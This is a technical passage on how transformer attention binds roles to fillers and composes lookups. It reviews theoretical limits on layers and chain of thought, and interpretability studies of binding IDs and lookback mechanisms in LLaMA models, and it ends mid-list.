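Elhage and colleagues explain that heads can use separate subspaces, which are sets of directions in the residual stream. A head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream has hundreds in small models and tens of thousands in the largest. If one head always writes agents to one subspace and another head writes patients to a different one, the subspace that holds the python's vector shows whether the python is the agent or the patient. These subspaces are similar to the slots of early networks, except that they are created by training. They also share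 a drawback with slots, which is that later layers have to learn to read each one separately.

Trained transformers do store relations in this way. The best-known case is the induction head, which continues a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. Millière and Buckner (2024) illustrate it in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* with the text "the cat sat on the mat. The cat". At *sat*, a head in an early layer copies the preceding token, *cat*, into a subspace for previous tokens. At the second *cat*, a head in a later layer compares its query with the contents of that subspace at every earlier position. It finds *cat* stored at *sat*, so it copies *sat*, which makes that word more likely to come next.

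The role here is "the token before this one", and the filler is *cat*. The early head writes this binding into the stream, where it stays until the later head reads it. The same mechanism works for any preceding token, which is why Millière and Buckner compare the subspace to a variable in a computer program. Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads develop only in models with at least two attention layers, as expected if one layer has to write the binding and another has to read it.

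### Passing a compound from layer to layer

A compound that fills a further role needs the same treatment on a larger scale. Some position has to hold a vector for the whole event, and a later head has to retrieve that vector. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways in which the output of an earlier head can affect a later one:

- In query composition, it changes the later head's query, and so what that head retrieves.
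- In key composition, it changes the keys, and so which positions match a given query.
- In value composition, it changes the values, and so what the later head copies from a position.

Suppose a model reads "The ranger saw the python attack the alligator. The keeper saw the lion attack the goat" and must say which attacker the ranger saw. Looking up the agent of an attack is not enough, because the python and the lion both fill that role. They get equal scores, so the output is an equal mix of the two. A model could still solve the problem as follows, again assuming that it has access to the whole text and that earlier layers have marked the basic roles.

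1. At each *attack*, one head retrieves the agent and another retrieves the patient, and they write them to different subspaces. The first *attack* now holds a compound in which the python attacks the alligator. Meanwhile, a head at each *saw* retrieves whoever did the seeing.
2. At each *saw*, a head in the next layer retrieves the thing seen. It finds the word *attack*, and copies the event assembled there into a subspace for things seen. This is value composition, because the copied information came from earlier heads. The whole attack now fills a role in the seeing.
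3. At the position where the model must answer, an earlier head has already fetched *ranger* from the question. A later head uses it to form a query, which is query composition. The keys at the two *saw* positions contain *ranger* and *keeper*, which earlier heads put there, so this is also key composition. If the ranger's key scores 4 and the keeper's scores 0, the first *saw* gets a weight of 0.98. The head copies the agent of the event stored there, and the answer is the python, with a 2% trace of the lion.

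In a GPT-style model, *saw* has no access to the words after it, so these steps would have to happen at later positions, such as the full stops. The attack still becomes a single item that another head can find and move, while its own agent and patient remain distinct.

The procedure shows that attention layers can build a compound and use it as a filler, and why this takes much more than a single lookup. A single event took 1,000 numbers in the earlier tensor product example, but a head with 128-dimensional values can copy at most 128. The model must therefore compress the event or split it among several heads that all attend to the same position.

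Nesting also uses up layers. To represent "The vet heard that the ranger saw the python attack the alligator", a model following this procedure needs another copying step, in which *heard* receives everything gathered at *saw*. Proofs about what a fixed number of layers can compute make this concern more precise.

Finally, these abilities do not automatically carry over from one level of nesting to another. With tensor products, the same agent vector unbinds the agent at any level. In a standard transformer, each layer has its own weights, and copying the event from *attack* to *saw* puts its agent in a new subspace. A head that retrieves agents at one level may therefore not work at the next, unless training has produced a similar head in a later layer or the model has learned to copy the event back to a standard place. This could explain the puzzle that Kurth-Nelson and colleagues left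 open. A network can have the first type of composability because a single head has learned it, but lack the second because the necessary sequence of heads has not developed.

Researchers can test whether a model relies on such sequences by removing one kind of composition at a time. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, did this with a two-layer model that had one attention head per layer and no feed-forward networks. The model received two names and a repeat of one of them, such as "John Mary John", and had to produce the other name, "Mary". Adhikari subtracted the first layer's output from the input to the queries, keys or values of the second layer's head. Accuracy fell by about 100% without query composition, 93% without value composition and 27% without key composition.

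So the second head relied heavily on what the first had written. But an accuracy near zero is worse than guessing between the two names, which suggests that the subtraction removed information and also pushed the model toward wrong answers. The task was also very small, with six names and 60 possible sequences. Every training batch contained all 60, so the model never encountered a new combination. A network with two heads in a single layer also solved the task perfectly, so the task can't show that composition between layers is necessary.

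### How close this is to symbolic computation

Dhayalkar extends the reading of attention as unbinding to the whole transformer, which he treats as an approximate vector symbolic architecture. Heads bind and unbind, and the residual stream adds many bound pairs in a vector of fixed size. He says a good approximation needs nearly orthogonal keys, attention concentrated on a few tokens, and normalisation that keeps the geometry of the vectors consistent. When these conditions fail, bindings interfere with each other, which he thinks explains why language models confuse variables or swap roles.

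The worked example supports part of this account. With a score of 4, attention behaves much like unbinding with a little noise, and with a score of 1 it fails the concentration condition. But orthogonality matters less than he suggests. Two keys with a dot product of 0.6 gave weights of 0.98 and 0.02 once the query vector was long enough, so a head needs a large enough gap between the scores.

The example also lacks the usual kind of binding operation. A vector symbolic architecture combines a role and a filler into a new vector, whereas a softmax head keeps the key and the value separate and returns only fillers. Its output counts as a bound pair only if the head also writes it somewhere that identifies the role, as an induction circuit does. Attention by itself therefore resembles unbinding more than binding.

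Dhayalkar's paper is a conceptual review and reports no new experiments. It proposes useful measurements, such as how well a probe can recover a filler from its role and how quickly errors increase as bindings accumulate. Until someone makes these measurements and compares them with a model's mistakes, the explanation of those mistakes remains a hypothesis.

Smolensky and colleagues are more critical of the standard transformer, which they call a "first-generation" form of neurocompositional computing, their term for computing that combines continuous vectors with compositional structure. They credit much of the recent progress in AI to this limited form, but think that reasoning and language need structures that a network encodes explicitly. They propose a modified transformer in which each position generates role vectors, retrieves a filler for each role, and stores the tensor product of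 each filler and its role. With the vectors from the tensor product example, and ignoring the small weights, the agent lookup would return a grid with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 0), and the patient lookup would return one with rows (0.8, −0.6) and (0, 0), whereas ordinary attention gave the same output for both.

This fixes an omission, and is more flexible than giving each head its own subspace because the roles can vary with the input. But the claim that the rest of the network cannot access the relations in a layer is too strong, because the induction head writes such a relation into the residual stream and a later layer uses it. A standard network has to learn to do this, whereas the modified architecture has it built in.

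Smolensky and colleagues used a simple copying task to test how much the difference matters. Networks had to reproduce sequences of five digits, but in the training data no digit appeared in the position matching its value, so 4 was never fourth. The researchers trained 100 networks of each design and counted how many learned to copy every possible sequence. About a third of the transformers and more than two thirds of the modified transformers did, but none of the recurrent networks did.

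The result supports building in role vectors, although ordinary transformers also handled digits in new positions well, and their accuracy hardly fell with more such digits. The recurrent networks tended to swap neighbouring digits, which avoided the unfamiliar arrangement. But the task only requires putting a familiar filler in a new role. No sequence is part of a larger one, so the experiment does not test the abstract, nested structures for which Smolensky and colleagues think the standard transformer is inadequate.

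The philosopher Raphaël Millière takes a position between these two. In *Compositionality Without Classical Constituency* (2022), he proposed that transformers perform an approximate, "soft" kind of variable binding by moving information between subspaces that act as memory. In *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning* (2024), he calls this binding "fuzzy" and adds that the subspaces do not always work like separate memory slots. The independence of roles and fillers is therefore a matter of degree. He uses this account to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma, arguing that such networks have real constituent structure without merely implementing a classical symbol system.

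In the worked example, retrieval can be fuzzy in two ways. A head that gives every agent a weight of 0.58 blurs all fillers equally. A head can also vary its weight with the filler, giving the python 0.965 and the crocodile 0.58. This second head is sharper on average, but its roles and fillers are less independent, and it is the kind of head that Millière's claim about degrees of independence concerns. Blurring also matters, especially for compounds, because it accumulates over successive lookups. If nothing removes the blur between steps, three lookups with a weight of 0.965 leave about 90% of the correct filler, while three with a weight of 0.58 leave about 19%. Feed-forward layers may remove some of the blur, since they can process what one head has retrieved before the next head uses it.

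However, attention does not have to be fuzzy in either sense. With a score of 10 and two competitors, the correct filler gets a weight of about 0.9999, and if the key ignores the filler, every animal gets the same weight. A head with both properties is hard to distinguish from one that looks up a variable. So whether a transformer offers an alternative to classical symbols or a way of implementing them may depend on what the particular model has learned. Millière and Buckner (2026) are more cautious in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, concluding that transformers can learn systematic computations over vectors with latent compositional structure, but leaving open whether this amounts to a classical architecture.

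## What can be proved about composing with attention

Training determines how sharply an attention head retrieves fillers, but some limits hold whatever a network has learned. Theorists can prove that no setting of the weights lets a transformer of a given size do a task, or construct a setting that does. Most of their theorems concern function composition, applying one mapping to the result of another. For example, finding the birthday of Chopin's father takes one lookup to find that his father was Nicolas Chopin and another to find that Nicolas was born on April 15, 1771.

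Composing functions is different from building a compound. After the two lookups, a network can discard Nicolas and keep only the date, but to represent a compound such as "the python attacked the alligator", it must keep both animals and their roles available for later use. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) make a similar point in a footnote to *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, where they call composition a specific mathematical concept and compositionality an informal category that is "vastly more general".

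Still, finding something inside a nested compound takes a chain of lookups, as with the question of which attacker the ranger saw. Pronouns can form chains too. In an example from Peng and colleagues, "it" refers to "this deficiency", which refers to the fact that transformers occasionally hallucinate. So a proof that a network can't compose functions also implies a limit on how well it can read compounds, at least in texts as long as the proof requires. A proof that it can compose functions is much weaker evidence that it can handle compounds, because it would also have to assemble an event, store it and put it in a new role.

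### Why one attention layer is not enough

Peng and colleagues proved that a single attention layer cannot reliably compose two functions if

*H*(*d* + 1)*p* < *n* log₂ *n*

Here *H* is the number of heads, *d* is the number of elements in each head's output, *p* is the number of bits per element, and *n* is the number of entries in each function's table.

Suppose a prompt lists *n* people's fathers, then the birthdays of *n* fathers, and ends with the name of one person. The layer must produce the birthday of that person's father at the last position. The proof measures how much information about the birthdays can reach this position:

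1. Each head returns a weighted average, which is a sum of weighted values divided by a sum of weights. The birthday facts contribute *d* numbers to the first sum and one number to the second. Over all heads, this comes to *H*(*d* + 1)*p* bits.
2. The head's query depends on the person's name. It can't depend on who the father is, because the layer is only now looking that up. The bits from the birthday facts would therefore have to cover every father who might turn out to be the right one.
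3. There are *n*ⁿ possible birthday tables if each father can have any of *n* birthdays, so it takes *n* log₂ *n* bits to tell them all apart. With fewer bits, two different tables must send the same message. These tables disagree about at least one father, and if he is the one in question, the layer gives the same answer for both and is wrong for one of them.

A layer with 12 heads, 64 dimensions per head and 16-bit numbers can receive 12 × 65 × 16 = 12,480 bits, so the limit applies once the tables have about 1,220 entries. With 96 heads of 128 dimensions, it applies from about 14,350 entries. The theorem also gives a minimum error rate for randomly chosen tables and queries. For the smaller layer, this minimum is 14% at 2,000 entries and 30% at 10,000. The minimum never exceeds one third.

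These numbers are large compared with the structures in an ordinary sentence. Ten events need only about 33 bits, so the theorem cannot explain why a network would confuse two attacks in a short story.

The theorem is also less about composition than it seems. Peng and colleagues point out that the proof makes almost no use of the fathers. The same reasoning applies to a prompt that lists many birthplaces and ends "where was Einstein born?", if the answer must appear at the last token. That token isn't "Einstein", so the query formed there has no information about whose birthplace to look up. One layer cannot look something up under a key that it has to retrieve in the same step. A second layer removes the problem because it can read what the first has written, as in an induction circuit.

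Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues (2025), in *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers*, proved that the limit holds even with infinite precision, although a number with unlimited digits could encode a whole table. They split the input in two, for example into the father's identity and the table of birthdays. They then find the size of the largest set of fathers for which every possible pattern of yes and no answers to "Was he born on January 1?" comes from some table. The set includes all *n* fathers, because their birthdays are independent. A layer with few heads, few dimensions and a small output network can't produce so many patterns, however precisely it computes. But the theorem shows only that the layer must grow as some power of *n*, so it gives no threshold to compare with a real model.

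### What more layers allow

Real language models have dozens of layers, and limits for several layers are much harder to prove. In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved the first such limit that doesn't rest on an unproved conjecture. It applies to decoder-only (GPT-style) transformers.

Chen and colleagues' task chains *L* lookups. Suppose each step asks for a person's employer in a particular year. The prompt gives the employment tables in reverse order of use, with the years at the end. They proved that *L* layers cannot solve this if *Hdp* is at most *n* raised to the power 2^(−4*L*), where *n* is now the length of the prompt. With *L* + 1 layers, a very small network can solve it.

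The theorem implies almost nothing about practical sizes. For two layers, the exponent is 1/256. With 12 heads of 64 dimensions and 16-bit numbers, *Hdp* is 12,288, so the theorem guarantees failure only for prompts of about 10^1047 tokens or more. It is valuable because it shows that the number of layers matters in principle, and that one extra layer can do what would otherwise take a far wider network.

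The result depends on the order of the prompt. Positions in the tables come before the years and can't access them, so they can't work out any step in advance. The network has to follow the chain from the end of the prompt, one step per layer. In an encoder, where every position can access the whole prompt, the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of *L*. A decoder could use the same shortcut if the years came first.

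Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, show how the shortcut works on a task that extends the induction head. The network starts from the last token, finds the previous occurrence of the same token, moves to the token after it, and repeats from there. In the sequence "b a e b c a b e b d e a", the last token is *a*. The previous *a* is followed by *b*, so one hop gives *b*. The *b* before that one is followed by *c*, so two hops give *c*.

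Every position can compute its own first hop at the same time, so *k* hops need not take *k* steps. In the next layer, each position attends to the position it points to and copies that position's pointer, which gives it a pointer two hops back. Another layer extends this to four hops, and another to eight. Sanford and colleagues proved that a decoder with one head per layer can complete *k* hops in ⌊log₂ *k*⌋ + 2 layers (the brackets mean rounding down), so six layers are enough for up to 31 hops.

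They also argue that a small network cannot do much better. Their proof assumes the widely believed conjecture that many machines with limited memory, working in parallel, need a logarithmic number of rounds to tell one large ring of points from two rings half its size.

They trained transformers with two to six layers on sequences of 100 tokens from a four-letter alphabet, with up to 16 hops, and the networks behaved much as the theory suggests. Four-layer networks did well on up to 4 hops, five-layer networks on up to 8, and six-layer networks on up to 16. The attention patterns also matched intermediate pointers from the construction, which suggests that the networks had learned a similar method.

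Recurrent networks, and transformers with linear approximations of attention, do worse on this task. They need either *k* layers or, for a fixed *k*, a size that grows in proportion to the length of the text. Both compress the earlier text into a summary of limited size, whereas softmax attention keeps every position available, so a transformer using it can follow all the pointers in parallel.

State-space models, a newer relative of recurrent networks, have similar limits. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) proves that a single layer must be wide to compose two functions, and *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026) gives a bound for longer chains and several layers. So chained lookups are hard for state-space models as well as for attention, and attention is one of the better tools for them.

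Depth also helps with tasks other than chains. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) studies depth-first search, which explores a network of linked points by following one path as far as possible before turning back. In a densely linked network of *N* points, a one-layer model needs a size (heads times width times precision) that grows with *N*². A two-layer model needs a size of little more than *N*, and adding further layers exponentially increases how far ahead the model can search.

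No fixed number of layers is likely to be enough for chains of unlimited length. Peng and colleagues observe that a transformer's computation can run in working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length. Most complexity theorists believe this is too little memory for some basic problems, such as deciding whether a series of permitted steps leads from a starting point to a goal. If they are right, a transformer with a fixed number of layers must fail on large enough cases of these problems when it has to answer immediately. But this limit applies only to chains longer than roughly the logarithm of the prompt's length, and nobody knows at what size failures must begin.

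### Relations among three things

A chain of lookups is relatively easy when each lookup has one answer. Chopin had one father, so after the first lookup the network has only one name to carry forward. Deciding whether Ann and Bob share a co-author is harder. Ann may have 50 co-authors, and a head that attends to all of them returns their average, which makes it hard to check each one against Bob's list.

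In Kozachinskiy and colleagues' version of this task, each token describes a pair of people. To connect Ann and Bob, the model must find two other tokens that share a third person, such as one recording that Ann wrote with Carol and one recording that Carol wrote with Bob. Standard attention scores each token separately against the query, so neither score can depend on whether the two tokens name the same third person.

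They proved that a small one-layer transformer cannot solve this task, even with infinite precision. A two-layer transformer can solve function composition, but they saw no way to solve this task with any fixed number of layers. *Indexing* (2026), which reviews known limits and presents new ones, reports their conjecture that no such solution exists for small transformers. It adds that nobody has yet proved any limit for multi-layer transformers with infinite precision.

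Their remedy, Strassen attention, scores pairs of tokens together. For a position *i* and two other positions *j* and *k*, the score is

(**f**ᵢ · **g**ⱼ + **g**ⱼ · **h**ₖ + **h**ₖ · **f**ᵢ) / √*d*

The network computes the vectors **f**, **g** and **h** from each token, much as it computes queries and keys. A softmax over all pairs of tokens turns the scores into weights, and the head uses these weights to average the element-by-element products of each pair's values.

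The new middle term measures how well the two retrieved tokens fit each other. In the example of Chopin's father, suppose the prompt names three people's fathers and gives each father's birthday. A match between "Chopin" in the question and "Chopin" in a father fact adds 4 to the score, and a match between the father's name in both facts also adds 4. The correct pair of facts scores 8. Of the other eight pairs, four have one match and score 4, and four have no match and score 0. If the head considers only these nine pairs, the correct one gets a weight of 0.93, so a single layer retrieves the birthday.

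Scoring every pair for every position would normally take work proportional to the cube of the text's length, *n*. But the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the weights split into three tables, each comparing tokens only two at a time. Multiplying these tables as matrices gives the result, in time that is theoretically proportional to *n*^2.372 with the fastest known method. For 1,000 tokens, *n*² is a million, *n*^2.372 is about 13 million and *n*³ is a billion. These figures ignore constant factors, which are very large for the fastest methods, so the practical saving is smaller.

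Kozachinskiy and colleagues trained one-layer networks on four tasks. Only Strassen attention and an older, cubic-time form of three-way attention reached high accuracy on all four, and Strassen attention trained faster. They did not compare it with a deeper standard transformer, the alternative most designers would consider. *Poly-attention* (2026) proves that one layer of Strassen attention needs a number of heads that grows almost in proportion to *n* to compose three functions. Strassen attention therefore extends composition by one function, and extending it further again requires another layer or an operation that takes even more computation.

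### Must the parts be independent of their context?

Sargsyan (2026), in *Functorial Neural Architectures from Higher Inductive Types*, makes a more sweeping claim, that softmax attention is incompatible with compositionality itself. The theorem uses a property called segment-independent compositionality. A network has it if there is some way of combining outputs, written ⊕, that meets three conditions:

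- For any two segments *w*₁ and *w*₂, the output for the joined text equals output(*w*₁) ⊕ output(*w*₂).
- The network computes the output for a segment from that segment alone.
- When outputs are sequences, the part of the joined output that belongs to *w*₁ depends only on output(*w*₁).

Sargsyan proves that a network with a softmax layer over the full input lacks this property for all but exceptional settings of its weights. Each position in *w*₁ receives a weighted sum over all positions, including those in *w*₂, and softmax weights are never exactly zero, so *w*₂ always contributes. Changing a token in *w*₂ changes its key and value, which changes the output in *w*₁ and breaks the third condition.

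Sargsyan concludes that a transformer can learn to approximate compositional behaviour but can never achieve it exactly, and that nothing guarantees the approximation will hold for longer inputs. The warning about longer inputs is fair. The lack of exactness matters less than it sounds, because a small attention weight on the wrong token need not change the word the model chooses. Computers also round very small weights to zero, which in 32-bit arithmetic happens once a token's score is about 110 below the best one.

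The proof doesn't cover GPT-style models, in which changing *w*₂ can't affect the output in *w*₁. A matching condition on *w*₂ would exclude them too, since later positions attend to earlier ones.

The main problem with the definition is that it requires a property language doesn't have. In "When it was hungry, the python attacked", "it" refers to the python. If "alligator" replaces "python", "it" refers to the alligator. A network that records the referent at "it" lets the second half of the sentence affect the first, so it violates the third condition by interpreting the pronoun correctly. Sargsyan acknowledges that one could satisfy the definition by blocking attention between segments, but this would remove the global context that attention is meant to provide. Van Gelder's functional compositionality requires reliable procedures for building wholes and recovering their parts, but it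 doesn't prohibit one segment from affecting another.

The paper's experiments show the same tension. In one, a string of letters describes a path around two touching circles, with one letter for each circle, and a network has to draw the path. The networks trained on strings of one or two letters. On strings of ten, a network that draws each letter's loop separately and joins them placed every segment on the correct circle, while a transformer placed only 14% correctly. The task consists of independent parts, though, which suits a network that draws them separately. The transformer also got only 33% right on two-letter strings, so it was already doing poorly at a length used in training.

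Another experiment used a Klein bottle, a surface on which going around one loop reverses the direction of the other, so the effect of a letter depends on what came before it. On strings where this dependence matters, it is wrong to treat segments as strictly independent. Joining separately drawn segments of these strings gave an average error of 1.52, and adding a learned correction for the reversal reduced it to 0.82.

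### Building a transformer that follows rules

The most direct reply to claims of impossibility is to build a transformer that does the task. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) presents a programming language for symbol processing and a compiler that turns its programs into a transformer's weights. The transformer needs no training, and the researchers know what every connection does.

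Programs in this language are production systems, a classic design in symbolic AI. Each rule, or production, has a condition that certain variables have certain values, and an action that writes new values into other variables. In the compiled network, each layer carries out one rule. A match between query and key checks the condition, and the retrieved value performs the action. Each variable has its own subspace of the residual stream.

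Their main test is filling in templates. The prompt contains one example, in which "the program was translated by a compiler" becomes "translated (a compiler, the program)", followed by a new sentence, "my big dog was chased by a small black cat". The network should then produce "chased (a small black cat, my big dog)". To do this, one part of the program labels each token with the section of the template it belongs to and its position in that section. Another part uses these labels to find the answer's tokens in the right order.

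The labels act as roles and the phrases as fillers. "My big dog" moves as a unit, and any other phrase could replace it, even a string of random symbols. So attention can support the first type of composability exactly, with new fillers and roles that the network picks up from a single example. Smolensky and colleagues also proved that their language is Turing-complete, so it can express any computation a computer can perform, given enough time and memory.

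The compiled network, however, uses all-or-nothing attention instead of softmax, with ties going to the leftmost or rightmost match. The language also allows a network to repeat layers and to pass its final state at one position to the first layer at the next, as Smolensky and colleagues (2025) explain in the appendices to the published version. Standard transformers do neither. The paper also leaves composition and recursion, which the second type of composability needs most, for future extensions. A defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn could add that the network clearly implements a symbol system, which Fodor and Pylyshyn always accepted a network could do.

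### What written intermediate steps add

A language model can also get around a shortage of layers by writing down intermediate results, which is called chain of thought. Each token it writes becomes part of its input. To find the birthday of Chopin's father, the model can first write "Nicolas Chopin". In the next pass through the network, that name is available from the first layer and can serve as the key for the second lookup. In Peng and colleagues' proof, a single layer lacked this intermediate result.

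Writing out intermediate results provably increases what a transformer can compute. Chen and colleagues show that one layer can solve their chain of *L* lookups if it writes *L* intermediate results, while *L* layers of limited size cannot solve it without writing any. They also cite earlier work showing that a transformer that may write enough steps can simulate any polynomial-time algorithm.

But the number of written steps must grow with the task. Peng and colleagues proved that for long chains, the number of steps a single layer needs grows at least as fast as the square root of *n*/(*Hdp*). Sanford and colleagues found that a one-layer network of limited size needs at least *k* written tokens for *k* hops, whereas a deeper network can do the same hops in about log₂ *k* layers without writing anything. *Indexing* cites a later proof that if each head attends to a single position, one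 layer of any size needs exactly *k* steps to compose *k* functions. *Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree* (2026) cites a result by Yehudai and colleagues that for nested questions, the written text must grow with the depth of nesting.

The number of tokens required is often modest. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) analyses a list in which each entry points to another. The obvious method writes one token for each pointer it follows, so following 10 pointers through a list of a million entries takes about 10 tokens.

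Written steps may help with compounds for another reason. Heads that process events at one level of nesting may not work at the next, but writing the inner event down turns it back into ordinary tokens, which the same heads can process. A model that writes "The python attacked the alligator. The ranger saw this" needs no extra mechanism for the outer event except a way to work out what "this" refers to. The written sequence then partly fills the role that Kurth-Nelson and colleagues hoped something like replay would fill. But the theorems don't show that a model will write the right steps, and an error in one step can make all the later ones wrong.

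### Why a possible solution may not be learned

A proof of impossibility applies to every way of training a network, because training can't find weights that don't exist. A construction shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Training starts from random weights and gradually adjusts them to fit a limited set of examples, so it may settle on other weights that fit those examples equally well but fail on new ones. Smolensky and colleagues state that their work concerns "computability", not "learnability".

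Standard attention may have failed in Kozachinskiy and colleagues' experiment on function composition because the solution was hard to learn, even if one existed. They present its weak results as agreeing with their theory, but their tables had at most 30 entries, which take about 147 bits to specify. Peng and colleagues' inequality allows 272 bits for one head with 16 dimensions and 16-bit numbers, so it doesn't rule out a solution. The network also only had to answer yes or no, which requires even less information.

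Sanford and colleagues' networks are the encouraging case, since they learned something close to the known construction. But the conditions were favourable, because training mixed short chains with long ones and the test sequences were of the same kind as the training sequences. Sanford and colleagues say that why training finds such solutions is an open question.

In other cases, a transformer learns a solution that works only on familiar inputs. Sargsyan describes work by Liu and colleagues on automata, simple machines that update an internal state with each symbol they read. For a large class of these machines, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute the final state without going through the updates one by one. In experiments, these shortcuts failed on inputs unlike those in training.

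*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) gives one reason why this can happen. It examines when an idealised learner, which finds a transformer for each input length, can find a single solution that works for all lengths. For some tasks, such as checking whether the two halves of a text are identical, processing the second half requires too much information about the first. The learner's solutions must then grow with the length of the text, in their number of layers or heads, the size of their weights, or their precision. A real network has a fixed size, so one that learns to compare texts of 50 tokens perfectly may not have learned anything that works for 5,000.

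## How trained language models tie attributes to entities

To find out which solutions training produces, researchers have examined language models while they answer simple questions. A typical prompt lists pairs, such as "Box A holds an apple" and "Box B holds a banana", and then asks what is in one of the boxes. The researchers make up the pairs, so the model can't have learned them in training. Any record of the pairings must be in the vectors the model computes as it reads the prompt.

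General roles such as "box" and "contents" would not tie the apple to Box A, and the same problem arises when one tensor product grid stores two events. The model needs something that the apple and Box A share and that the banana and Box B lack.

### Binding IDs

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes that models tie attributes to entities using abstract tags called binding IDs. Suppose a text says that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand. On this account, the model adds one tag to the vectors at *Alice* and *France* and another to the vectors at *Bob* and *Thailand*. To say which city Bob lives in, the model finds the country with Bob's tag and gives that country's capital. A binding ID records only that two things belong together, so other parts of the network have to supply their roles, in this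 case that Bob is the resident and Thailand the country.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this mainly on a 30-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA. They ran the model on a second text about other people and countries, and copied the vectors at its first country over those at *France*. The model then answered questions about Alice with the new country's capital, and its answers about Bob stayed the same. When they also replaced the vectors at *Alice* in the same way, the model answered questions about the new person with the new country's capital, and gave all the answers roughly equal probability when asked about Alice. So a tag from one text also works in another text with different names.

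In another experiment, Feng and Steinhardt changed the apparent positions of tokens. LLaMA uses rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. Changing the angle makes a token seem to be somewhere else without altering its vectors. Swapping the apparent positions of the two people had almost no effect. Swapping those of the two countries had a small effect, because the model slightly favoured whichever country seemed to come later, no matter whom the question was about. The model therefore does not find Thailand by its closeness to Bob.

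The most direct test altered the tags. If a tag is a vector added to the country's vector, averaging the difference between the second country's vectors and the first's over many texts should cancel out the particular countries and leave the difference between the tags. Feng and Steinhardt estimated this average from 500 samples. They then added it to the first country's vectors and subtracted it from the second's, which should swap the two tags. They did the same for people. The table gives the accuracy of the answers, corrected for the model's general bias toward some answers.

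| Tags exchanged | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| People only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Accuracy near zero means that the model consistently gave the other person's city, since guessing between the two cities would have been right about half the time. Exchanging both sets of tags made people and countries match again, and accuracy recovered. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

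The model also used the altered bindings in further reasoning. In a harder task for a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, the question also gave the favourite colour of the resident of each of several cities and asked which colour one of the people liked. For the first person, exchanging one set of tags reduced accuracy from 73% to about 25%, and exchanging both sets restored it to 71%.

Tags also transferred between tasks. With three people and three countries, removing the differences between tags reduced accuracy to about one third, the level of chance. Tag differences from the same task restored it to 88%, those from a task about people's favourite foods to 80%, and those from a task about coloured shapes to 71%. The model confused tags that lay close together, much as overlapping role vectors cause crosstalk. The effects were stronger in larger models in both LLaMA and Pythia, another open family.

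Feng and Steinhardt also found an exception to binding IDs. They gave a 13-billion-parameter model a multiple-choice task in which lines such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive" assigned a letter to each answer. They then copied in the vectors at the end of each line from a prompt with the letters exchanged. This almost completely switched the model's choices, although the words at those positions were the same in both prompts. If the model had used binding IDs, the copied vectors would have held only the word and the line number, so its choices should not have changed. The model apparently stored the letter and the word together in one place, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding.

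Researchers have since checked for binding IDs in other models by shifting the tags. For example, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) shifts the vector at the queried name and tests the shift on new names. Researchers can also run such a test on a network without attention, so finding binding IDs in a transformer doesn't by itself show that attention is responsible for them.

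### Order and lookbacks

*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found that the tags lie in a low-dimensional subspace that mainly encodes order. Alice and France would then share a tag meaning "first", and Bob and Thailand one meaning "second". This is compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's experiment, because they changed the tokens' apparent positions after the model had written its tags. A tag can therefore record that Bob came second even if the heads that read it don't use Bob's position.

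*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how a model uses such tags, mainly in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. In one story, Bob fills a container with beer and Carla then fills another with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model must say what Carla believes her container holds.

They call the mechanism they found a lookback. The model copies one piece of information to two places. One copy, the address, sits beside something worth retrieving, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token. A head at the later token uses the pointer to form its query, the query matches the key formed from the address, and the head fetches the payload. Answering the question about Carla takes two lookbacks:

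1. The model copies the order tags of Carla and her container to *coffee*, where they serve as an address. It also copies them to the end of the question, where they serve as the pointer. The payload is the order tag of the drink, "second".
2. That tag then becomes the pointer for another lookup, which fetches the word *coffee*.

The second step is an example of query composition, since the result of one lookup determines what the next one looks for.

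To test the second step, Prakash and colleagues wrote a matching story with the characters in the opposite order and new drinks, so that the answer about Carla was "tea", the first drink. They then copied the vector at the final token from this story into the original run. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so by then the vector contained the answer itself. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the original story. That answer is wrong in the original story and doesn't occur in the other one, so the copied vector must have encoded something like "the first drink". The result was consistent across 80 cases. It is much stronger evidence than an ordinary swap, because a vector that held only an answer could not have produced "beer".

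Other stories included a sentence about whether one character could see what the other was doing. In these stories, the model used another lookback to add what the observed character knew. Between layers 24 and 31, copying vectors only at that sentence or only at the question did not change the answer, but copying them at both did. This would be expected if a pointer has to match an address, because changing only one of them breaks the match.

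### Three ways to retrieve the same item

With two characters, "second" also means "last", so order is an easy cue to use. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that order is much less reliable in longer lists and that models also use two other cues. A small example shows how they told the three apart:

| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
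| Group 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Group 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Group 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

They copied the vector at the last token of the second prompt into the first, at a layer just before the model retrieves its answer. The new answer depends on what the copied vector contains:

- In positional retrieval, the vector says "group 2", and the first prompt's second group gives "jam".
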